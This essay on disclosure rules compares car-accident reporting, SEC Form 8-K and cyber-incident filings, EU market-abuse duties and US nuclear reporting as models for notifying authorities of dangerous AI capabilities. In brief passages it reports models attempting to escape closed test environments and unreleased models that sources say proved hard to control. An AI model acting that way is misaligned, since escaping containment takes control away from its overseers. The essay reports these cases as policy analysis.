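# Disclosure triggers in finance, nuclear safety and public health as models for AI capability notification

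## What is a disclosure trigger, and why would AI capabilities need one?

A disclosure trigger is a rule that states which event or finding someone must report, to whom and by when. Such rules exist where one party learns of a danger or valuable news before others with a stake in it. A company on a US stock exchange must tell investors if it goes bankrupt. The operator of a nuclear plant must tell the regulator about certain failures of safety equipment. Governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that may spread across borders.

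Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position. They test their models before anyone else can use them, and sometimes a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. A few laws already require developers to report AI incidents, mostly ones that have caused harm. In a capability notification, a developer would report that a model had gained a specified dangerous ability, whether or not it had caused harm.

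### The six parts of a trigger

California's rule for reporting car accidents is a simple example of a disclosure trigger. A driver must file a form with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) after any accident that injures or kills someone or does more than $1,000 of damage (California DMV, *Report of Traffic Accident Occurring in California (SR-1)*). The duty applies regardless of fault (California DMV, 2020). A driver who misses the deadline can lose their licence, according to FindLaw's legal guide *California Car Accident Report Basics*. Like any complete disclosure trigger, the rule has six parts.

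| Part | What it settles | California car accident |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What kind of thing counts | A traffic accident |
| Threshold | How serious it must be | Any injury or death, or damage above $1,000 |
| Who decides | Who judges whether the event qualifies | The driver |
| Clock start | The moment from which the deadline runs | The accident itself; the driver has 10 days |
| Recipient | Who receives the report | The DMV, in addition to any police report |
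| Penalty for silence | What happens to someone who does not report | Possible loss or suspension of the driving licence |

It is easy to overlook when a reporting deadline should start. A driver knows about a crash at once, so a deadline of ten days from the accident is fair. But a company may not discover a break-in to its network until months later, when a deadline counted from the break-in would already have passed. Rules for such cases can start the clock when the company discovers the event, when it reasonably believes that a reportable event has occurred, or when it formally decides that one has. The later the clock starts, the more a company can gain by delaying its investigation or its decision.

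It also matters who decides whether a duty to disclose applies. A car crash usually involves two drivers with the same duty to report it, so one who stays silent risks being exposed by the other. When an AI developer tests its own model in private, no other party shares that duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies determine for themselves whether it applied to them. Few companies disclosed anything, and outsiders could not tell whether the silent ones were breaking the rule, a situation known as "null compliance".

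Penalties also need care, because penalizing a company for failing to report an event is different from penalizing it for the event itself. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine US industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. A company that expects a fine for its mistakes has a reason not to report them, so a trigger works best when the company would be worse off staying silent than reporting.

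### Missed events and needless reports

If a threshold is too high, important events go unreported, and if it is too low, the recipient gets unnecessary reports. California's damage threshold for reporting accidents was $750 before 2017, according to FindLaw. Raising it to $1,000 spared drivers the paperwork for a $900 dent, but it also meant the DMV no longer received those reports. Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, as long as the method of sorting events stays the same. Reducing both at once requires better information about each event.

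The right threshold for reporting depends on the loss *M* from missing a serious event and the loss *N* from a needless report. If *p* is the probability that an event is serious, reporting makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*N*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *N*/(*M* + *N*). If *M* is 99 times *N*, people should report anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being serious. For a possible catastrophe, the ratio of *M* to *N* is much higher, and the formula seems to imply that people should report almost everything.

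In practice, *N* does not stay fixed. The thousandth needless report does more harm than the first, because by then it delays someone from reading the report that matters. AI developers could easily produce that many. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, were working with security researchers to investigate tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken problematic steps, such as trying to escape a closed test environment. Most of the cases had caused no known harm in the real world, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

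Raising the threshold to serious harm would prevent an excess of reports but lose much useful information. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm, so a rule limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all the incidents the hospital could learn from. Bommasani and colleagues would still begin with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widen it after reviewing the reports, because over-inclusive criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". This seems right for common harms, where the agency can learn from an early miss what to add. It is less reassuring for rare and catastrophic harms, where the first miss may be disastrous.

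### Bright lines and judgement

A bright-line trigger applies whenever a specified event occurs, and nobody has to judge whether it is important. In California, for example, a driver must report any car accident that injures someone, however slightly. A judgement trigger applies only once someone decides that an event is important enough. Much of the law for listed companies uses judgement triggers based on materiality, which is the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important.

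Companies have found ways around both. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, presumably because a thief cannot read it. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari, which found that companies then failed to report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. The fall suggests that the gap had mattered, although complaints are only an indirect measure of what companies were hiding.

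Vague disclosure rules make it easier for companies to dispute what they must report. When US road-safety regulators left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulators had identified.

AI rules have so far also relied on a fixed threshold. They often single out frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. One advantage of this measure is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. But Bommasani and colleagues consider it a weak predictor of risk and would use it,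 if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Regulators want to know what a model can do, which is harder to reduce to a number.

### Telling an authority and telling the public

A trigger may require a report to an authority, to the public, or to one and then the other. Publicity lets more people act on the information and makes it harder for an agency to ignore a report. It can also help an attacker, or cause alarm before anyone knows how serious the matter is.

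A recent case shows the difficulty. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods. Even so, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The companies say they reported "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this because the companies also withheld the exact dates of discovery.

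*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a middle course in which developers would give commercially sensitive details of how they build and deploy models only to government. They would share information about risks and safeguards with government, other participating developers and independent experts. The cryptography case suggests a further restriction, because a report that a model can break something may hint at how to break it.

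### Three established regimes

Finance, nuclear safety and public health have had decades to work on these problems, and each uses disclosure for a different purpose.

In finance, a company listed in the United States files a public Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, when certain events occur between its regular reports. This is meant to keep the market fair, so that insiders do not trade on news that other investors lack.

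In nuclear safety, the plant operator reports to a national regulator, and governments notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and affected countries of accidents whose radiation may cross a border. These reports help protect people near the plant and let other operators learn from the failure. The threshold for reporting can be far below actual harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts many precursors as reportable, meaning events that did no serious harm but show that a safeguard failed or was missing.

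Under a public health treaty, the International Health Regulations (2005), governments notify the WHO of events that may call for an international response. They use a decision chart, the Annex 2 instrument, to help judge which events qualify. Early notice gives other countries time to prepare.

Like a nuclear plant operator, an AI developer runs a hazardous system, and like a listed company, it has commercial reasons to choose when it discloses. None of the three regimes matches AI exactly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the fields differ a great deal. Learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

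### Incidents, capabilities and unreleased models

Most existing definitions concern incidents, which have already happened, rather than capabilities, which are things an AI system has become able to do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, defines an AI incident by actual harm and an AI hazard by harm that could plausibly follow. A dangerous capability might count as a hazard on a broad reading, because the definition covers a "circumstance" as well as an event. Legal definitions are usually narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy-oriented definitions, including the one in the EU's AI Act, rest on harm that has occurred. Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, list dangerous capabilities as a separate item for developers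 to report, alongside harms and near misses.

The cryptography findings fit the separate item best. The statement describes no attack. The mathematical weaknesses had always been there, but people working with AI models had become able to find them. Such a capability need not even be a precursor in the nuclear sense, since every safeguard may have worked.

A trigger for capabilities has to work differently from one for incidents, because an incident has a date and often a victim who can complain, while a capability may grow gradually during training. The developer usually learns of it through a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. A developer that runs fewer evaluations will therefore have less to report.

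The question has become more pressing because developers use some of the strongest models internally, for their own research and engineering, without releasing them. In a second Axios article, on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said that these models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are unnamed, and it is hard to judge from outside how bad the control problems are. The gap in power is easier to believe, because an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and neither company disputed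 the gap in its quoted reply.

Until now, AI developers have often disclosed information about a model when they released it. For example, Anthropic published a system card, a document that describes how a model behaved in tests, with its Opus 5.5 model in September. If a developer never releases a model, no release prompts disclosure, even though the developer may be running the model every day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

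There is a serious case for waiting to require capability reports. Bommasani and colleagues note that a rigorous science of AI evaluation does not yet exist, so the reports would rest on tests that experts may dispute. But they also observe that a model can be evaluated once it exists, whereas its effects on society can be measured only after deployment. A threshold based on the number of outside users would never apply to a model that stays inside the company.

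## When must a listed company tell investors about an event?

Under US law, a listed company files an annual report and three quarterly ones. Between those reports, it must file a Form 8-K only when an event on that form's list occurs. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), one of the cases that define a material fact, the Supreme Court noted that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to speak. Stock exchange rules go further and call for prompt release of important news, but courts generally do not let investors sue over violations. What investors learn between regular reports therefore depends largely on which events are on the Form 8-K list and who decides whether one has occurred.

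### The events on Form 8-K

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote Form 8-K, and the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* explains most of the form's items to investors. Some items require a company to report whenever a specified event occurs, others require it to judge whether the event is material, and a few are voluntary.

| Item | What the company reports | Type of trigger | Clock start |
|---|---|---|---|
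| 1.03 | Bankruptcy or receivership | Bright-line | The court filing or order |
| 3.02 | Private share sales above 1% of the class (5% for smaller companies) | Bright-line | A binding agreement to sell |
| 4.01 | The auditor's dismissal or resignation, or a new auditor | Bright-line | The change itself |
| 5.02 | A top executive's departure or appointment | Bright-line | The decision or notice |
| 1.01 | A material agreement outside the ordinary course of business | Judgement | Signing |
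| 2.06 | A material write-down of assets | Judgement | The company's conclusion that it must take one |
| 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | Judgement | The company's determination that the incident is material |
| 8.01 | Anything else the company considers important | Voluntary | None |

Companies must report most Form 8-K items within four business days. The count starts on the first business day after the event, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024). A report on a Monday event is due by Friday, and one on a Tuesday event is due by the following Monday, six calendar days later. The SEC had proposed two business days before it rewrote the form in 2004. According to the law firm Cooley, commenters objected that this left too little time for analysis and risked premature disclosure, and the SEC settled on four.

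The 2004 rules also gave companies a limited safe harbour, which protects them from some fraud claims if they fail to file certain reports. It mainly covers items that require a quick judgement, such as material agreements and write-downs, and the SEC later extended it to cyber incidents. It does not cover a company's failure to report its own bankruptcy, because deciding whether to report that requires no difficult judgement.

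Bright-line items are easy to apply, but they also capture a lot of routine news. Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy*, used a language model to label the events in 292,984 filings made between January 2022 and June 2026. They measured how far each company's share price moved around the filing, on a scale where a filing with no news would average about 1.0. The average was 1.32 for chief executive departures and 1.06 for routine officer appointments, which companies report under the same item. It was close to 1.0 for the hiring of an auditor.

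The largest price movements followed events that have no item of their own. Clinical trial results averaged 2.75, and companies mostly report them under the voluntary Item 8.01. The same was true of nine of the fifteen types of event that moved prices most, including regulatory decisions and completed mergers. This doesn't show that companies would publish everything important without being required to, because the study measured the size of each price movement but not its direction. Companies are usually happy to announce good news, so bad news that nobody outside the company knows about yet is a harder test of a disclosure rule.

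### What makes a fact material

The legal definition of a material fact comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). TSC's shareholders had voted to sell the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned about a third of TSC's voting shares. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the documents sent before the vote had left out facts about how much control National had. A lower court held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this standard too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important or, put another way, that the fact would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

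Justice Thurgood Marshall justified the higher bar by arguing that, under a lower one, companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information. This is the same problem of needless reports, except that investors have no duty to read them.

In *Basic*, the Supreme Court extended the *TSC* test from existing facts to events that might never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had been in merger talks with Combustion Engineering, and in 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied them three times. In December 1978 it announced that it had accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued because they had missed the higher price. Some courts had held that merger talks became material only once the two sides agreed on price and structure, which would have given companies a clear rule. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends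 on the probability that an event will occur, balanced against its magnitude for the company.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and the company learns of a 10 per cent chance of an event that would wipe out 30 per cent of its value. The expected loss is 0.10 × $30, or $3 a share, which is $300 million for a company worth $10 billion. An investor who knew would pay about $97 for the share, so a court could easily find the fact material even though the event will probably not happen. If the chance were 1 per cent, the expected loss would be 30 cents, and a reasonable investor might not care. If it rose to 50 per cent as the company investigated, the expected loss would be $15, and few people would doubt that the risk mattered.

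The Court spoke of balancing probability and magnitude, though, not of multiplying them. A 3 per cent chance of losing everything has the same expected cost as the 10 per cent chance above, but many investors would find it more alarming. The Court also did not say how large an expected loss must be to count as material. It returned to materiality in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about a cold remedy that some doctors had linked to loss of smell. The manufacturer argued that such reports could not be material until there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected that threshold because doctors, regulators and investors all act on weaker evidence.

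Accountants had meanwhile come to presume that an error of less than 5 per cent in a financial statement was immaterial. Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), issued by the SEC's staff, allows 5 per cent as a first step but rejects relying on it alone, because a small error can conceal something important. If analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share and the true figure is 98 cents, an error of about 2 per cent hides the shortfall. Other small errors can turn a loss into a profit, keep the company within the terms of a loan or raise the managers' bonuses. With a fixed percentage, a dishonest manager would also know exactly how much he could safely misstate.

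Materiality has a more basic limit as a model for safety reporting, because it counts harm to other people only to the extent that it also hurts the company. Suppose a company worth $100 billion learns of a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to outsiders, of which the company would have to pay only $1 billion. The expected damage to outsiders is $1 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is $10 million, or 0.01 per cent of the company's value, which an investor could reasonably ignore. Damage to the company's reputation might raise the loss to shareholders, but it would be strange to make public safety depend on the company's reputation.

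### Cyber incidents, step by step

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, on cybersecurity incidents, is the item most like a report on a dangerous AI system, and it is an obvious starting point for the AI item that some people have proposed for the form. Before the rule creating it took effect on 18 December 2023, companies had only general guidance from 2011 and 2018. Most companies that reported serious attacks did so in their annual reports, and they described the cause and impact in varying detail (SEC, 2023).

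A company that discovers an incident must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. The four-day clock does not start at discovery. The SEC had first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", according to a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Debevoise (2023). The final wording gives companies more room to investigate, but the SEC would still consider it a breach if the board committee responsible for the decision deliberately put off its meeting.

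Once the company determines that the incident is material, it has four business days to file. If a company discovers a break-in on Monday 2 March 2026 and decides on Tuesday 10 March that it is material, its report is due on Monday 16 March. If the four days ran from discovery instead, the report would be due on Friday 6 March.

The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company. It need not include technical details if disclosing them would hinder the response. If the company does not yet know a required detail, it must file what it has and amend the report within four business days of learning it. About half of the companies that reported under Item 1.05 in its first year filed an amendment, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). One had blamed a foreign government for the attack and later corrected this to a criminal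 group.

A company may delay its report if the US Attorney General determines in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, by 60 more. The company cannot delay on its own authority or to protect its commercial interests.

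AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken phone and text-message records for nearly all its customers. The Justice Department twice approved a delay in disclosure, and AT&T filed under Item 1.05 on 12 July. It wrote in the filing that it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The SEC's staff asked why, if so, it had used an item reserved for material incidents. According to Debevoise, the staff later rejected AT&T's argument that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe.

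Among companies that did file, there is little sign that starting the clock at the materiality decision, rather than at detection, led to long delays. Debevoise calculated that the median time from detecting an incident to reporting it under Item 1.05 was 4.5 business days, and nearly half filed within four. The mean was 7.88 days, so a few took much longer. These figures exclude companies that put off the materiality decision indefinitely or decided that the incident was immaterial.

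### The move to the voluntary item

In the first months of the rule, many companies used Item 1.05 while saying that the incident had not had a material impact. They may have reported early to avoid missing the deadline. This made it hard for investors to tell serious attacks from minor ones. On 21 May 2024, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had determined to be material and to report others elsewhere, for example under Item 8.01.

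Companies responded quickly. Debevoise counted the companies that reported cyber incidents under Item 1.05 from the day the rule took effect, and under Item 8.01 from the start of 2024.

| | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 | Share using Item 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the May 2024 statement | 17 | 6 | 74% |
| After it, to the end of 2024 | 9 | 28 | 24% |

Reports under Item 1.05 became more informative after the statement. Of the seven companies that identified a material impact in their first filing, five filed after it.

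The pattern had continued by 21 May 2026, when Debevoise's running tally reached 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, with five that had used both (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026). That would mean only three new users of Item 1.05 in the nearly 17 months since the end of 2024. The true number is probably higher, because *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) had already found 36 companies by November 2025. Block's 54 reports seem to include follow-ups to the same incident, since three of them come from UnitedHealth.

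The most recent count, by Dolphin and colleagues, runs to June 2026 and classifies filings by what they describe, regardless of the item used. Their model labelled 309 filings since January 2022 as cyber incidents, of which 48 came under Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect, companies have reported about two thirds of such incidents under other items, mainly 8.01. That implies roughly 145 filings about incidents in the two and a half years after the rule took effect, compared with roughly 165 in the two years before. These numbers are uncertain because a stronger model rated only 73 per cent of the labels across all types of event as correct, but they don't suggest that the rule made companies report more incidents on Form 8-K.

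It is unclear why companies use Item 8.01 so often. Perhaps most of the incidents really were minor, in which case the system is working and investors are getting some extra information. Or companies may be using the voluntary item to appear open while avoiding a formal determination, with its deadline and required contents. The counts fit both explanations, and they leave out companies that said nothing at all. When the SEC wrote the rule, it suspected that such silence was common. The SEC has penalized companies for misleading reports about earlier attacks, but according to ComplianceHub.Wiki there was no known case over a late or inadequate report under Item 1.05 itself.

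Share prices are one way to check whether companies are reporting the right incidents. Block found that prices fell by an average of 3.07 per cent between the day before an Item 1.05 report and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 per cent on average, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43 per cent. The sample is small, and the study did not adjust for movements in the wider market. But the difference makes sense, because the same attack does less harm relative to the size of a larger business. A very large company could therefore suffer an attack that harms millions of people and reasonably conclude that it would not matter to investors.

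### The European duty to disclose

Article 17 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation sets a general duty instead of listing events. A listed company must publish any inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information means precise information that is not public and would be likely to have a significant effect on the share price if it were. The same duty covers a cyber-attack, a merger and a chief executive's resignation, so the rule doesn't need a new item for each new kind of event. The drawback is that every report depends on judgement.

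The EU's Court of Justice also weighs uncertain events differently from the US Supreme Court. In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), an investor complained that the carmaker had waited too long to announce that its chief executive was leaving. The court held that a future event can count as inside information if there is a realistic prospect that it will occur, and that a larger effect on the share price does not lower the probability required. A 10 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent of a company's value is probably material under *Basic*, but the possible loss might not count as inside information in the EU. The company might still have to publish the facts that create the risk, since those already exist.

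Because the European duty is broad, it comes with a general right to delay. A company may hold information back if immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests, if the delay would not mislead the public, and if it can keep the information secret. If the information leaks, the company must publish it as soon as possible. When it publishes, it must also tell its national regulator about the delay. It must explain in writing how it met the conditions, though some countries require this only on request. A US company that decides an incident is immaterial sends no such notice. The European approach gives companies more freedom to wait, but it leaves a record that a regulator can check afterwards.

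The EU narrowed the duty in 2026. Under the old rules, each stage of a merger or a change of chief executive could be inside information, so companies had to publish news of unfinished negotiations or go through the formal steps for delaying it. Since 5 June 2026 they have had to publish only the final event in such a process, as soon as possible after it occurs. They must keep the earlier stages secret until then, and the ban on insider trading still applies to anyone who knows about them. The reform also replaced the condition about misleading the public with a more concrete requirement that the information a company holds back must not contradict what it last told the public on the subject.

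Requiring disclosure only when a process is complete suits mergers, where an early announcement may wreck the deal and most investors lose little by waiting for the signature. It is a worse fit for a hazard that grows in stages, because outsiders would learn of the danger when they had the least time to prepare.

### The 2026 review and the dispute over Item 1.05

The SEC is also trying to reduce what companies must disclose. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, the main rulebook for company disclosures outside the financial statements. He argued that it produces too much immaterial information and cited Marshall's warning in *TSC* (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Several proposals have followed, though not all came from the review. In May the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly (Newsfile,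 *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). The same month it proposed withdrawing its 2024 climate disclosure rules, which had never come into force (Cooley, *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026).

On 16 September the SEC also proposed to abolish the rule that lets shareholders put their own proposals to a vote at company meetings (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments*, 2026). On 13 November it proposed to cut back disclosures about executive pay, though the existing rules stay in force for now (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026). None of these proposals is aimed at Item 1.05. But the one on half-yearly reports could make Form 8-K more important, because a company that chose them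 would go longer between regular reports, and events that did not trigger a Form 8-K could go undisclosed for longer.

The pressure on Item 1.05 comes mainly from banks. In May 2025 the American Bankers Association and other industry groups petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule (RANE, *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*, 2025). They argued that it adds to already complex reporting duties, confuses companies and investors, and could help attackers because a company may have to disclose an attack that is still going on. One ransomware gang had already tried to use the rule against a victim. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, AlphV said it had reported the victim to the SEC for failing to disclose its attack. Two of the SEC's commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had voted against the rule in 2023. Uyeda has since suggested simplifying companies' annual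 descriptions of how they manage cyber risk, which a separate rule requires (Wang, *SEC Soliciting Comments On Potential Deregulation Of Public Company Disclosures*, 2026).

Supporters of Item 1.05 can point out that before it, investors had to search annual reports for vague accounts of attacks from months earlier, while insiders who knew about an attack could sell their shares in the meantime. RANE adds that if the SEC enforced its cyber rules less strictly, some companies might spend less on security. Atkins's complaint about immaterial information carries little weight here, since Item 1.05 already applies only to material incidents and the SEC's staff have pushed companies to keep minor ones out of it.

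The banks have a stronger case about duplication and timing. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, provides for companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The SEC argued correctly that its own rule serves a different purpose, because reports that help an agency contain an attack don't inform people deciding whether to buy the company's shares. But Item 1.05 disclosures have to be public to reach investors, which creates a risk of helping attackers. A safety rule could reduce that risk by sending the first report to an authority.

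## What must a nuclear plant or a state report, and how fast?

The operator of a US nuclear plant first reports an event by telephone to the operations centre of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff answer day and night and record every call. The NRC then posts the notice on its website. Most events also require a fuller written report within 60 days. A 1986 treaty separately requires governments to warn other countries of an accident whose radiation may reach them.

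### Calls within hours

The telephone rule is 10 CFR 50.72, a federal regulation. The first version, in 1980, gave operators one hour to report any of 12 types of event. Later amendments dropped several types and sorted the rest by urgency, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, a draft study of further changes. The current list is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations (*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*). The main entries, apart from declared emergencies, are listed below.

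| Deadline | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A deliberate departure from the plant's licensed operating limits to protect the public |
| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned trip of a running reactor; emergency cooling water entering the reactor; a news release about safety |
| 8 hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier; the unplanned start of certain safety systems; a condition that could have prevented a safety function; the transport of a contaminated person to hospital |

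The deadlines reflect how soon the NRC might have to act. The NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), a reply to critics of the rule, explains that a four-hour report may call for a fairly prompt response, such as partly activating the agency's response plan. After an eight-hour report, the NRC may need to act within about a day, for example by starting a special inspection. Form 8-K, by contrast, gives a company the same four business days to report a bankruptcy or a new auditor.

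Operators must report an event within a set number of hours of when it happens, but they must also report an event they discover late if it happened within the previous three years.

A second regulation, 10 CFR 50.73, requires the written report within 60 days of discovery. The report must explain what happened clearly enough for an expert who does not know the plant to understand (eCFR, *Licensee event report system*). It must also describe earlier similar events at the plant and what the operator will do to prevent another. For each failed component, it must give the manufacturer and model number, so other plants that use the same component can check theirs.

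### Failures that harmed nobody

Many reportable events are precursors to accidents. In 2024 Dominion Energy notified the NRC that a containment structure, which holds in radioactive material if the reactor leaks, was out of service at Millstone, its plant in Connecticut. No accident was under way, but plants must report within eight hours any condition that could have prevented them from controlling a release of radioactive material.

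The same entry covers the systems that shut the reactor down, remove its heat and limit the consequences of an accident. Under the four-hour entry on emergency cooling, a plant must report cases in which the system sent water into the reactor and also those in which it should have but did not.

An operator need not report a broken component, such as a pump, as a lost safety function if a duplicate in the same system could have done the job. However, 50.73 requires a written report when a single cause disables duplicates together. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if the maintenance crew sometimes uses the wrong grease on both, and this disables the pair once in 1,000 attempts, the plant is about eleven times as likely to lose both pumps as its designers assumed, and it may run for years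 before anyone needs them.

### From an instrument reading to an emergency

More serious events fall into four emergency classes. The NRC defines them by the plant's condition and how radiation outside it might compare with the level at which authorities would consider evacuating people or telling them to shelter.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Radiation off site |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be degrading | No release that needs an off-site response |
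| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially, or may do so | At most a small fraction of the protective level |
| Site area emergency | Major functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Below the protective level beyond the site boundary |
| General emergency | Severe core damage has begun or is imminent, and the containment may fail | May exceed the protective level beyond the site |

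Definitions like these would be hard to apply in a crisis, so each plant writes emergency action levels in advance, which link particular readings and observations to a class. Many plants use a template, NEI 99-01, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. One part of it bases the class on the state of three barriers between the fuel and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment. The plant must declare an alert if either of the first two is lost, a site area emergency if any two are lost, and a general emergency if two are lost and the third is also lost or under threat.

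Suppose a plant's engineers have calculated that a reading above 10 roentgens an hour on a radiation monitor inside the containment means the cooling system is leaking, and that a reading above 500 means the fuel cladding has failed as well. At 14:00 the monitor passes 500. The shift manager checks that the instrument is working, looks up the reading and finds that the plant has lost both of these barriers. He can determine this without knowing which pipe broke or why.

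Under Appendix E of the NRC's reactor regulations, the plant must be able to declare the emergency within 15 minutes of the reading becoming available, which here means by 14:15. If the manager declares a site area emergency at 14:10, the plant has until 14:25 to tell state and local authorities. It must call the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than 15:10. By then it must also have switched on a data link that sends plant readings to the NRC. If rising pressure then threatens the containment, the manager must declare a general emergency, and the plant must call the state and local authorities and the NRC again.

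Appendix E gives nuclear plant operators 15 minutes to decide whether to declare an emergency, whereas Item 1.05 sets no fixed time for deciding whether a cyber-attack is material. Appendix E forbids operators to treat the 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the problem and avoiding the declaration.

Action levels cover only foreseen events. For any other event, the template allows the person in charge to declare an emergency on judgement alone. A plant that exceeds an action level must still declare an emergency, whatever that person's judgement.

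### Reporting before the cause is known

An operator may know little more than that something has failed after an hour, or even eight, but the NRC still expects a call by the deadline. While the event lasts, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments and whether its countermeasures are working. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", and keep a line open if the NRC requests it. Even in the written report, the operator has to give the cause of a failure only "if known", and the NRC can demand more information later.

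An incident in January 2015 shows why follow-up reports matter. During a storm, the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts lost its outside power supply and its reactor tripped, which the operator reported. About ten hours later, the operator sent a second notice because the plant's response had run into complications and some safety systems had failed. The NRC put its incident response centre into monitoring mode, although the event never met the criteria for an emergency.

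If an operator finds on closer analysis that an event was not reportable, it can retract the notice, and the NRC republishes the original with the reason for the retraction added. This makes it easier for operators to report events they are unsure about. A listed company has no equivalent, because investors may already have sold their shares by the time it corrects a filing. The NRC considered giving operators longer to report so that they could finish their analysis and avoid some retractions, but it expected this to save very little work.

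### Are there too many notices?

In 2018 the NEI petitioned the NRC to abolish the telephone reports for all events short of an emergency. It argued that they distract staff who should be dealing with the event, and that they duplicate what plants already tell the NRC's resident inspectors on site. It also claimed that in almost 40 years the NRC had never needed to act on such a report within hours to protect the public. Plant operators who supported the petition complained of over-reporting and retractions. One commenter estimated that each operator carries out 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end in a decision not to report. Another blamed words such as "seriously" and "could", which lead to long arguments about whether an event qualifies.

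The NRC rejected most of this in 2021, though it agreed to review each requirement. It replied that plants inform resident inspectors voluntarily, and that an inspector might not hear about a Friday-night reactor trip until Monday. The NRC had carried out 140 inspections in response to events between 2006 and 2018. After both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland tripped in 2015, it decided within about 24 hours to send a team.

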